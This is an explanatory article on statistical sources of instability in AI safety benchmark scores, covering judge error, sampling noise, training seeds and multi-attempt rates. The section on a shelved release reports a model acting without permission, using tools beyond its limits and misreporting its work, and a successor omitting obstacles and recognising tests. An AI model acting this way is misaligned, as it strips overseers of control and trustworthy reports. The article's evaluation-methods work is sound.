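# Sources of instability in measured safety performance of AI models

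## What a safety score measures and what makes it unstable

A safety score is a number that summarises how an AI model behaved in a test for harmful behaviour. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, usually in a document called a system card, and other people use them to compare different models or a new version with the old one. The most common kind of score is the share of tests that a model passes or fails. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks (standard tests that different people can run on different models) and found that 79% use this share as their main or only measure, typically without indicating how much chance could have affected it.

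Safety scores change from one test to the next, sometimes by amounts that would be alarming if the model itself had changed that much. The model may have changed, but a score can also change because of chance, because the test measures something other than harm, because the test cases changed, or because someone trained the model to improve its score.

### From a model to a score

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random from the likelier candidates, so the same request can get a harmless answer one time and a harmful one the next. To test a model, an evaluator sends it a set of requests and records one or more answers to each. A judge, which may be a person, a small classifier, or another language model following written instructions, then marks each answer as harmful or harmless. The evaluator averages the results. If 8 answers out of 200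 are harmful, the harmful-response rate is 4%.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a typical safety score, the "safe completion rate". This is the share of test cases in which the model's response and actions stay within the company's safety policies. The test conversations represent difficult cases from real users' traffic, and OpenAI chose cases that its existing models were still handling badly. It also tested its flagship model without the additional filters that protect users of the finished product. Both choices tend to raise the measured failure rate, and OpenAI warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

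Every stage of a safety evaluation can distort the score. *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, examines these stages in order: choosing the requests, automatically searching for prompts that bypass the model's safeguards, generating answers, and judging them. The paper argues that noise and bias from these stages can at times make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

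### Target, proxy, protocol and estimand

The *target* is the safety property one wants to know, such as how often a model does harm in real use. Nobody can observe it before release, and for some harms nobody would want to. In an explainer on safety evaluations, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) gives the example of biological weapons. Evaluators measure something intermediate, such as whether the model can supply relevant information or shorten the planning, rather than carrying out attacks to see whether the model helps.

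That intermediate measurement is a *proxy*, a score that stands in for the target. A proxy can be useful without being proportional to the target. Yu and colleagues point out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the actual harm.

The *protocol* is everything the evaluator fixes about the test: the requests, the prompt wording, the sampling settings, the number of attempts, the tools, the judge and the scoring rule. It can affect the score as much as the model does. In one test, OpenAI gave models tasks in workplace software and counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised transactions and leaked data. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, produced one 18.8% of the time. OpenAI then added a policy to the instructions telling the model when it must stop and ask the user for approval, and the rate fell to 8.0%. The same change lowered the rate for GPT-5.6 Luna, a sibling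 model, from 19.7% to 7.2%. Sol therefore looks slightly safer than Luna without the policy and slightly less safe with it, though the differences are small enough that chance might explain the reversal.

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a test is meant to estimate, stated before anyone runs it. "How often does the model give harmful answers?" is too vague to be one. Suppose that every request has a 4% chance of drawing a harmful answer each time someone sends it. The chance of at least one harmful answer in ten independent attempts is then

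1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 34%.

Suppose instead that 8 of the 200 requests draw a harmful answer every time and the other 192 never do. The rate stays at 4% however many times the evaluator tries each request. A test with one attempt per request cannot distinguish these two models, although an attacker who can try repeatedly would find them very different. Some evaluators therefore choose to measure success over repeated attempts. Gray Swan, a company that builds automated attacks on AI systems, worked with OpenAI to estimate how often at least one of 15 attempts to hijack the model with planted instructions would succeed. The estimates were 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

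What a safety score measures also depends on whether it accounts for how common each type of request is in real life. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model fails to refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. Claude 3 Haiku, an older model from the developer Anthropic, failed to refuse 2.2% of self-harm requests and 15.2% of sexual ones on a public benchmark, roughly a sevenfold difference. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests made up 0.05% of the total and sexual requests about 5.9%. Multiplying these rates gives about 1 query in 90,000 for self-harm and 9 in 1,000 for sexual content, a difference of about 800-fold. (The paper prints a lower value for sexual content, but it doesn't match the paper's own inputs.) The calculation is crude, since it treats every failure to refuse as a harm and assumes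 that benchmark requests resemble real ones, but it shows that two reasonable ways of measuring how unsafe a model is can give very different results.

### Bias, variance and standard error

Once there is an estimand, one can ask how far the score is likely to be from it.

*Bias* is the average error over many repeats of the same test. If a judge misses one in five harmful answers and never flags a harmless one, a model that gives harmful answers 5% of the time will score 4% on average. Testing the model on 20,000 requests instead of 200 would not reduce this bias.

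*Variance* describes how widely scores scatter around their average. Suppose an evaluator runs a 200-request test five times, with fresh requests each time, and gets 3%, 5%, 4%, 2.5% and 5.5%. The average is 4%. Adding up the squared distances from that average and dividing by four (one less than the number of runs) gives a variance of about 1.6 squared percentage points. The square root, about 1.3 percentage points, is easier to read.

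This typical distance of a score from its own long-run average is the *standard error*. An evaluator can estimate it from a single run. For a rate *p* measured on *n* independently drawn requests, with one answer each, the estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a rate of 4% on 200 requests, this is √(0.04 × 0.96/200) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points, close to what the five repeats gave. Halving the standard error takes four times as many requests.

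Evaluators often report a 95% confidence interval, which extends about two standard errors on either side of the score. If they reran the test and recomputed the interval many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the test's long-run average. For the 4% score, the interval runs from roughly 1.3% to 6.7%. OpenAI reports such intervals for its jailbreak tests, which use prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the cybersecurity prompts, with an interval from 88.4% to 94.4%.

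An interval like this accounts only for chance. It would be just as narrow if the judge were careless, and it would not cover a mistake in running the test. Nearly three weeks after publishing the Astra card, for example, OpenAI revised the model's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

### Three meanings of "unstable"

People who call a safety score unstable can mean three things. One is the *spread* of scores when an evaluator repeats a test or varies its protocol, as in the five repeats above. Another is the *change* between two dated scores, such as one from March and one from June. The third is the *gap* between the score and the target, which can exist even if nobody repeats the test.

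A test can give consistent scores that are far from the true value. Suppose a model's true rate of harm is 7%. Test A has a bias of −3 points and a standard error of half a point, so its result is nearly always close to 4%. Test B has no bias and a standard error of 2 points, so its results mostly fall between about 3% and 11%. B is typically more accurate, though anyone who saw only the repeated scores would trust A. A test's average squared error is its bias squared plus its variance, which is 9.25 for A and 4 for B. Taking square roots, A typically misses by about 3 points and B by 2. Averaging nine independent runs reduces B's typical error to about 0.7 points but leaves A's at about 3.

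A score of zero is the extreme case, because the results have no spread. One of OpenAI's tests measured whether a model would try to get around a block that an automatic reviewer had just placed on an action. Astra never did. Even so, OpenAI later expanded the card's discussion of limitations to stress that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

The change between two scores can be informative even when neither matches the true rate. With the judge who misses one harmful answer in five, a rise in the true rate from 5% to 8.75% raises the score from 4% to 7% on average, so the measured change has the right direction but is slightly too small. This only works if the judge keeps making the same mistakes. OpenAI re-runs older models for the comparisons in its cards and advises against direct comparison with scores from earlier cards, because its policies,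 graders and datasets change over time.

### From 4% to 7%

Here is an invented case to carry through the rest of the discussion. In March a developer tests a chat model on 200 requests, and the judge marks 8 answers as harmful, which makes 4%. In June the developer tests a later version, and the judge marks 14 answers out of 200, which makes 7%. The published summary gives the two percentages and omits whether the requests, the judge and the settings stayed the same. Any of four drivers could produce this change without the later version being any less safe:

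- Sampling noise: both versions would score 5.5% in the long run, and the finite draw of requests and answers happened to favour the March test.
- Proxy error: the answers are as harmful as before, but the developer has switched to a stricter judge, so the score now stands in a different relation to the target.
- Distribution shift: the June requests include more of the kinds that either version handles badly.
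- Optimisation effect: the developer picked the March version out of many candidates because it did well on those 200 requests, which made its score flattering, and nobody picked the June version that way.

The fifth possibility, and the usual worry, is that the later version really does more harm. More than one of these explanations can be true at once. If the real rate rose by five points but an easier test hid two of them, the measured rate would also go from 4% to 7%.

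Real cases are mixed in this way. In its system card for the earlier model GPT-5.2, OpenAI reported that the "instant" version did worse on a jailbreak test than the version before it. OpenAI investigated and traced some of the errors to problems with the grader (its term for the judge), so the model was not responsible for the whole drop.

### A release decision that rested on internal tests

On 28 September 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its results in internal safety tests, about a month before the model's expected release. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on two safety evaluations, which the report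 did not name. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Jain as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation", or in how it told users about its work.

There is some reason to think the model really was less safe. The complaint was about recognisable behaviour. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. There is also a plausible cause. Jain said the model had become less "lazy" on difficult tasks, and a model that gives up less easily may also push past limits more readily. But the press accounts don't give scores or numbers of test cases, or say whether both models faced the same protocol. Two worse results are weak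 evidence by themselves. If a developer ran twenty evaluations on two equally safe models, the newer one would do worse on about ten of them by chance. OpenAI presumably knew the sizes of the differences, but outsiders had to take its word. A false alarm would have made the company lose a flagship launch, while a lenient judge could have let an unsafe model through.

OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November and published its system card the same day. By then it had resumed training its most capable systems after a brief pause, with their internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but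 was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had fallen short, so OpenAI's bar for release evidently allows some decline between versions even in that area.

According to the same summary, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, or recognising when it is being tested. Mowshowitz expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, and he concludes that similar scores indicate a decline. In the terms used here, he thinks the score has held steady while the gap has grown. Checking this would require measuring how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

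## Sampling noise from test items, repeated runs and training runs

Chance is the easiest of the four drivers to put a number on. Anyone who knows the March and June percentages and the number of requests can estimate how far luck alone might have moved them, without access to either model. The estimate takes some care, because chance enters a score at three points:

- The evaluator draws a finite set of requests from all those that could have been in the test.
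- The model draws one answer, or a few, from the many it could have given to each request.
- The developer trained the model from one random *seed*, the number that starts a computer's random-number generator. In training, the seed settles such things as the order in which the model sees its data, and another seed would have produced a slightly different model.

### Requests and answers

Each request has some chance of drawing a harmful answer on any one attempt. The *between-request variance* measures how much that chance differs from one request to another. The *within-request variance* measures how much the answers to a single request vary: for a request with chance *p* it is *p*(1 − *p*), and one averages this over the requests. For a test with *N* separate requests and *R* independent answers to each,

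Var(mean) = between-request variance / *N* + within-request variance / (*N* *R*).

The square root is the standard error of the score. Miller (2024) set out this textbook statistical method for language-model tests in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, when most published scores had no error bars.

More requests shrink both terms, but more answers per request shrink only the second. If an evaluator gave a model the same 200 requests a thousand times, they could measure very precisely how it handles those 200, but they would learn nothing more about how it would handle a different 200.

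With one answer per request, the two variances add up to *p*(1 − *p*) for the overall rate *p*, so the test can't show how large each one is. The table gives the standard error, in percentage points, for three invented models, each with a harmful-response rate of 4% and tested on 200 requests.

| How the harmful answers are spread | 1 answer each | 10 answers each | Unlimited answers |
|---|---|---|---|
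| Every request has a 4% chance | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 8% of requests have a 50% chance, the rest none | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4% of requests always draw one, the rest never | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

Some evaluators run the same test several times and report the spread of the results as the error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example of how this misleads. Suppose that model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right, model B gets 52, and both always repeat their answers. Reruns would show no spread. But with a fresh set of 100 questions, A's result would typically move by about 5, so B's lead of 2 means very little. Reruns are enough only if the evaluator cares about just those particular questions, as a developer might with a fixed list of requests that its model must never fulfil.

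The formula also assumes that the requests are independent. Evaluators often write several versions of one request, and a model that mishandles one version will probably mishandle the others. Survey statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each request and *ρ* measures how similar their results are, from 0 (no more similar than results for different requests) to 1 (identical). If the 200 requests were 20 ideas in ten wordings each, with *ρ* = 0.5, the variance would be 5.5 times as large. The standard error of the 4% score would rise from 1.4 points to 3.2, the same as for a test with about 36 independent requests.

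Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect by testing a small model on school mathematics problems. The score's standard deviation across repeated draws was 2.7 points when the 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten variants each. In the second case, the usual 95% interval was about as wide as in the first, but it contained the true value only 51% of the time. Safety requests may be less alike than variants of a mathematics problem, but readers cannot tell unless the evaluator reports the number of distinct ideas as well as the number of requests.

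### The three-point difference

Suppose that the March and June tests each used 200 separate requests, drawn independently, with one answer each. The March score has a standard error of 1.4 points and the June score one of 1.8. Independent errors add as squares, so the standard error of the difference is

√(0.04 × 0.96/200 + 0.07 × 0.93/200) ≈ 2.3 points,

and the 95% interval runs from about −1.5 to +7.5 points. The later version could be slightly safer than the earlier one or a great deal worse. If both versions had a true rate of 5.5%, a gap of at least three points in one direction or the other would still turn up about one time in five.

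With 2,000 requests per test and the same two percentages, the standard error falls to about 0.7 points and the interval runs from 1.6 to 4.4 points. Chance variation in the sampled requests and answers would then probably not explain the rise, but a stricter judge or a harder set of requests still could.

It would be a mistake to conclude from the smaller tests that nothing had changed. If the true rate really had gone from 4% to 7%, two tests of 200 requests would produce an interval that excludes zero only about a quarter of the time. Miller gives a formula for planning a test large enough to detect a difference of a chosen size. To detect this one 80% of the time, each test needs about

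(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.07 × 0.93) / 0.03² ≈ 900 requests.

The 1.96 sets the rate of false alarms at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real change at 80%.

### Putting the same requests to both versions

A developer that still has the March version can reduce the noise in the comparison by giving both versions the same requests. If the set happens to contain many difficult requests, both failure rates go up, and the shared part of the increase cancels out of the difference. Miller shows that this lowers the variance of the difference by 2/*N* times the covariance between the two versions' chances of failing on each request, where *N* is the number of requests. The reduction is therefore larger when both versions tend to fail on the same requests.

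The two percentages don't reveal this, so the evaluator has to compare answers request by request. Let *b* be the number of requests on which only the March version gave a harmful answer, and *c* the number on which only the June version did. The standard error of the difference is then

√[((*b* + *c*)/*N* − ((*c* − *b*)/*N*)²) / *N*].

Here are three ways in which 8 harmful answers in March and 14 in June could overlap, with the standard error and interval in percentage points:

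| Harmful in both | Only March | Only June | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 14 | 2.3 | −1.6 to 7.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 8 | 1.6 | −0.1 to 6.1 |
| 8 | 0 | 6 | 1.2 | 0.6 to 5.4 |

Pairing gains nothing when there is no overlap, but with complete overlap the interval excludes zero with only 200 requests. Because these counts are small, a sign test is safer than the formula. It uses only the requests on which the versions differed and calculates how often fair coin tosses would produce a split at least as uneven. That probability is 11% for a split of 2 to 8 and 3% for a split of 0 to 6.

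Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on tests scored for correct answers. With one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference was usually about the same as that of a single model's score. For a rate of 5.5% on 200 requests, that is 1.6 points, as in the middle row of the table. Wang also found that the noise left after pairing came mostly from the sampling of answers, so averaging several answers per question can reduce it a lot. On a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest detectable difference was about 11 points without pairing, about 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging. Wang's data include no safety tests, so gains of that size can't be assumed for them.

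### What zero harmful answers can show

The usual standard-error formula is unreliable when a test finds no harmful answers, because it gives an error of zero and shrinks the 95% interval to a single point at 0%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) criticise the usual interval for this in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, and their simulations show that it also tends to be too narrow in small tests with less extreme results.

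A direct calculation works better. If the true harmful-response rate were *p*, the chance of 300 harmless answers in a row would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. For *p* = 1%, this is about 5%, and for any higher rate it is smaller still. So an evaluator who sees no harmful answers in 300 separate trials can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. More generally, the upper bound after *N* clean trials is roughly 3/*N*. (An interval that also guards against errors on the low side reaches slightly higher, to about 1.2%.)

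A bound of 1% may not be reassuring, because a service that received a million requests of this kind would give 10,000 harmful answers at that rate. Lowering the bound to 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without a harmful answer. The trials also have to be independent. If the 300 answers came from 30 requests with ten answers each, and each request always drew the same kind of answer, the test would have only 30 independent trials and the bound would be about 10%.

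For small tests, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which works better than the usual interval for rates near zero. For 8 harmful answers out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 2.0% to 7.7%, while the usual one runs from 1.3% to 6.7%.

### Flips on single requests

Most safety tests collect one answer per request, which Larsen argues is unreliable in *The Instability of Safety* (2025). Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models (ones anyone can download) with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request under 20 sampling settings, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. *Temperature* controls how readily the model picks a less likely next piece of text, and at zero it always picks the most likely one. A judge sorted the 70,080 answers into refusals, partial compliance and full compliance.

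Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests flipped, meaning that the 20 answers did not all get the same label. For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that a single answer got a different label from the majority of the 20 answers 7.6% of the time (7.5% in a later revision).

A request that draws an unusual answer only 2% of the time still has about a one-in-three chance of drawing at least one in 20 attempts, which counts as a flip. Some flips are between a refusal and a partial refusal. When Larsen merged the three labels into two, the average flip rate fell from 24.9% to 17.8% or 11.4%, depending on which label the partial refusals were merged into. A few flips occurred because the judge gave different labels to identical answers. Part of the variation also comes from a change of protocol, since the 20 settings include four temperatures. With the temperature fixed, the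 average flip rate ranged from 7.8% at zero to 19.4% at the highest temperature.

These flips can make the verdict on an individual request unreliable, but they move the average score only slightly if the answers to different requests vary independently. Larsen doesn't report how much the average rate moved between seeds, but we can calculate a worst case. If 28% of the 876 requests were equally likely to get a harmful or a harmless answer, and the rest never changed, the within-request variance would be 0.28 × 0.25 = 0.07, and reruns would move the average by about √(0.07/876) ≈ 0.9 percentage points. The true figure is probably smaller, since many of the requests that flip lean strongly toward one verdict.

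The 7.6% error rate needs similar care because it measures how often a single answer differs from the majority answer to the same request, not how often the model gives harmful answers. If a model answers each request harmfully 4% of the time, single answers will correctly give an average rate of 4%. A majority vote over 20 answers would label nearly every request safe and put the rate close to zero. Larsen recommends voting for high-stakes decisions, but an evaluator who wants to know the rate should average the answers.

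### Noise at temperature zero

Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce random variation in answers, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions with a chance of being right that is spread evenly between one third and 100% across questions, so its average score is 67%. At temperature zero, it always gives its likelier answer, which rounds each chance to zero or 100%. The average rises to 75%, and the variance between questions rises about fivefold. In a safety test, the same rounding could remove a harmful answer with a 4% chance from the results, although users at normal settings would still sometimes get it.

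Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the randomness either. Servers handle several requests together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can give a slightly different total. When two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ too.

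Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested whether this affects refusals. With three small models at temperature zero, changing the serving conditions altered 0.51% of safety labels, compared with 0.14% of labels on ordinary questions. A reviewer read 63 of the suspect cases and found that 17 were real changes in behaviour. The others were scoring errors, such as an automatic scorer failing to recognise a reworded refusal. Correcting for these errors lowers the safety figure to about 0.16%, though the correction rests on one person's reading. Kadadekar also reran 55 suspect cases on the standard software, and 22 changed label. None changed on a version designed to give the same result whatever the batch size, which is good evidence for the rounding explanation on that system.

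In the running example, 0.16% of 200 answers is about a third of one answer. Across 15 models, Kadadekar found rates between 0% and 2.4%, and even the highest would alter about five answers in 200. Those changes would partly cancel out, since some go towards refusal and some away from it.

Larsen's results also suggest that an answer's wording changes much more often than its label. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B produced identical text in all five runs for 73% of requests, but a single answer's label matched the majority label 98.7% of the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which compared several models, graphics processors and batch sizes, found less variation in models that assign nearly all the probability to one next token, and in shorter answers.

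### Training runs

A training seed affects all of a model's answers, so its effect does not average out over requests. If a developer trains *T* models by the same recipe and tests each one, the variance of their average score has an additional term equal to the variance between training runs divided by *T*. Developers usually train only one model, so *T* = 1, and testing it on more requests does not reduce this term.

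Variation between training runs doesn't affect an estimate of how often the June version does harm, because that version is already trained and has its own rate, but it does matter for judging whether the June *training method* makes models less safe. Suppose that retraining with a new seed typically moves the true rate by 1.5 points. Two versions trained by equally safe methods would then typically differ by about 2.1 points, even if the developer tested both on a million requests.

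Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in safety scores in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They fine-tuned two small open models, meaning they trained them further, on harmless general questions and answers. They repeated each fine-tuning run with five seeds and saved a version of the model, or *checkpoint*, after each pass through the data. They then measured what share of 440 unsafe requests each of the 150 checkpoints fulfilled. In the most extreme case, a 1-billion-parameter model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another.

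That nine-point gap probably overstates the effect of the training seed. The tests ran at temperature 0.7, where sampling the answers adds noise of up to 2 points to each score. Five scores with that much noise would typically span between 4 and 5 points even if the models were equally safe. The gap was also the widest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and training length, and the widest of 20 such groups would span about 8 points by chance. However, the scores still varied between seeds at temperature zero, which points to some real difference between the models. Fine-tuning on this material raised the share of fulfilled requests in every case, so the direction of the main result was much steadier than its size.

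Evidence from other kinds of test is mixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports training the same model repeatedly, changing only the seed, and testing it on a fixed benchmark at temperature zero. The variation between training runs was roughly twice the error bar that people usually quote. Wang compared pairs of models that differed only in their training seed, and found more significant differences than chance would produce on one test but fewer on another. A developer can't safely rely on a training noise figure from someone else's model, and has to retrain its own to measure the noise, which is expensive for a large model.

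### One attempt or many

So far the quantity being estimated has been the chance of harm on a single attempt. The earlier calculation for ten attempts extends to any number *k*. If a request has chance *p* of drawing a harmful answer on each independent attempt, its chance of drawing at least one in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Averaging this over the requests gives the overall chance for *k* attempts.

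Over 25 attempts, the three invented models in the first table come far apart. For the one in which every request has a 4% chance, the figure is

1 − 0.96²⁵ ≈ 64%.

For the second model it is 8%, and for the third, which always gives a harmful answer to the same 4% of requests, it stays at 4%. The first and last cases are the extremes, so a one-attempt rate of 4% can mean anything from 4% to 64% over 25 attempts.

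An evaluator needs several answers to each request to estimate the rate for many attempts. If *c* of *n* answers to a request are harmful, the standard estimate for *k* attempts is the chance that *k* answers picked at random from those *n* include at least one that is harmful. For example, if one of 50 answers is harmful, the estimate for 25 attempts is 50%.

Larsen's data suggest that real models can be closer to the concentrated end. Of the 3,504 combinations of a request and a model, 454 (13%) produced full compliance at least once in 20 answers. For half of those 454, the expected number of attempts before the first such answer was about two or fewer. Much of the harmful behaviour therefore came from a minority of requests that these models handled badly much of the time. Collecting more answers per request would do little to reduce the noise from that minority, because the score would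 still depend on how many of those requests were in the test.

Error bars for success on one attempt also don't apply to success within many attempts. In Qiu's mathematics test, the 100 problems from ten templates gave a standard deviation of 9.2 points for success on one attempt and 5.7 points for success within 16. For one attempt, widening the usual 95% interval to allow for the shared templates made it contain the right value at least 93% of the time, but for 16 attempts the same correction produced intervals that did so only 76% of the time.

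## Proxy error from judges and incomplete tests

More requests and more answers make a score steadier, but they don't bring it closer to the target if the test measures the wrong thing. The systematic difference between the score and the target, called proxy error, can arise in three ways. The judge may mark answers wrongly. The requests may leave out part of what matters, such as long conversations or most of the world's languages. The score may also track something other than safety, such as the model's general capability or how often it sounds as if it is refusing.

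### How a judge's mistakes change the score

Judging mistakes are the easiest of these errors to correct, because people can read a sample of the answers and see where the judge went wrong. Two rates describe the mistakes. The *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of harmful answers that the judge marks as harmful, and the *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of harmless answers that it marks as harmful.

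Let *p* be the true share of harmful answers and *q* the share that the judge marks as harmful. Harmful answers contribute *p* × TPR to the score, and harmless ones, which make up 1 − *p* of the total, contribute (1 − *p*) × FPR. So

*q* = *p* TPR + (1 − *p*) FPR.

Solving for *p* gives the correction

*p* = (*q* − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Epidemiologists use the same formula to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

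In the running example, suppose that both versions of the model have a true rate of 3% and that the judge catches 90% of harmful answers. If its false positive rate is 1.3% in March and 4.4% in June, the expected scores are

March: 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.013 ≈ 4.0%

June: 0.03 × 0.90 + 0.97 × 0.044 ≈ 7.0%.

In a test of 200 requests, the judge would catch about five of the six harmful answers in either month. It would wrongly flag two or three of the 194 harmless answers in March and eight or nine in June. Correcting each month's score with that month's error rates gives the true rate of 3.0% both times. An evaluator who corrected the June score with the March error rates would get 6.4% and wrongly conclude that the rate of harmful answers had doubled.

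When harm is rare, false alarms affect the score far more than missed harms do. At a true harm rate of 3%, each percentage point increase in the judge's false positive rate adds 0.97 points to the score, while the same increase in its true positive rate adds only 0.03. Even if the March judge had caught every harmful answer, the score would have risen only from 4.0% to 4.3%.

The correction depends on accurate estimates of the judge's error rates. Suppose people check 300 harmless answers and find that the judge wrongly flagged four. The estimated false positive rate is 1.3%, but its 95% interval (by the Wilson method) runs from 0.5% to 3.4%. A score of 4% could correspond to a true rate from 0.7% to 3.9%, even before allowing for sampling noise in the score. If nobody has measured the error rates, the score can at best give a range for the true rate.

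### Checking judges against people

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) compared the verdicts of four judges, all published in 2024, with about 6,600 human labels. The researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and put them to four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used five types of attack, ranging from sending the request unchanged to automated searches for a version that gets past the model's refusals. A fifth judge selected the answers it classified as harmful. People rated those answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

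The paper's label counts are inconsistent. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired people to label another 4,272. The total is 6,642, as in the abstract, but the introduction gives 6,442. The paper also describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The percentages, rather than the counts, were probably swapped, because the paper also reports that the number of answers fell at each step up the scale, so the three harmful levels could hold at most 60% of the answers. So about 22% of the flagged answers were harmful, and by the human standard the first judge was wrong about nearly four in five of the answers it flagged in this sample.

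To test the other four judges, the researchers selected 2,746 answers, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better (the paper reports 57% in one place and 53% in another). Accuracy also depended on which model had written the answers. For requests sent unchanged, one judge correctly judged 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma 27B. An evaluator therefore can't safely use a judge's error rates on one model to correct another model's score.

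Error rates like these would make the correction nearly useless. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, TPR − FPR equals 2 × accuracy − 1. At 57% accuracy, the correction therefore divides by 0.14, which makes any error in the score about seven times as large.

However, the near-chance accuracy applies only to answers that the first judge had flagged. Most attempts end in an obvious refusal, which almost any judge would mark correctly, and few of those refusals can have reached the labellers. Judges also tend to find the same answers difficult. When the other three judges were all wrong about an answer, the remaining one could be right as little as 17% of the time. Selecting answers that looked harmful to one judge therefore probably made the others look worse than they would on the full set.

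False alarms can also inflate attackers' success rates. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of the answers it produced, so false alarms accumulate with the number of tries. One type of attack made up to 10,000 tries per request. Over that many tries, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in a thousand would raise about ten false alarms. This attack appeared to be the most successful in one of the paper's comparisons, but it became the least successful when the researchers multiplied each success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged answers that people also considered harmful.

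Multiplying by precision can overcorrect when a request has several flagged answers. With a precision of 22%, a single flagged answer has a 22% chance of being harmful, but the chance that at least one of ten is harmful would be 92% if the judge's mistakes were independent. The paper therefore recommends collecting several flagged answers per request.

Precision also says nothing about the harmful answers that the judge missed. The true rate is

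*p* = *q* × precision + (1 − *q*) × (share of unflagged answers that are harmful),

and nobody labelled the unflagged answers in this study. In the running example, the judge's precision is 68% in March and 39% in June. Multiplying each score by its precision gives 2.7% in both months, which removes the false rise but leaves out the 0.3 points of harm that the judge missed.

The human labels are a proxy too. The labellers rated whether the model was trying to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its instructions would fail in practice.

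### Rewording the judge's instructions

When the judge is a language model, its error rates also depend on how the evaluator words its instructions. To test this, Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one answer from each of six models to each of the 400 HarmBench requests. A single judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then marked the answers under 12 sets of instructions that used the same definition of harm. The instructions varied in whether they asked the judge to assess each claim in the answer separately or to give an overall verdict, and in whether they gave it the role of an expert. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

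DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for the same answers, a difference of 24.2 points. Most of this came from phrasing, since wordings within a single combination differed by up to 20.1 points. The six models' rates varied by 13.4 points on average. Kimi K2.5 provides a real version of the running example, with a rate of 3.9% under one wording and 7.0% under another.

GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2.1 points, and DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every wording, but the models in the middle changed places in the ranking. On copyright requests, which made up a quarter of the set, the rate moved by 39.6 points, perhaps because people could also disagree about whether a close paraphrase is harmful. No other category moved by more than 5.4 points, so a test without copyright requests would probably be much less sensitive to wording.

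Zhang had no human labels, so the study can't show which wording is right. A second experiment used three different judge models, but it doesn't separate the judge's effect from the wording's. GLM-5, the harshest judge, received only the third wording from each combination, and those wordings had also produced the highest rates with Claude. Measuring the judge's share of the total spread requires testing every judge with every wording.

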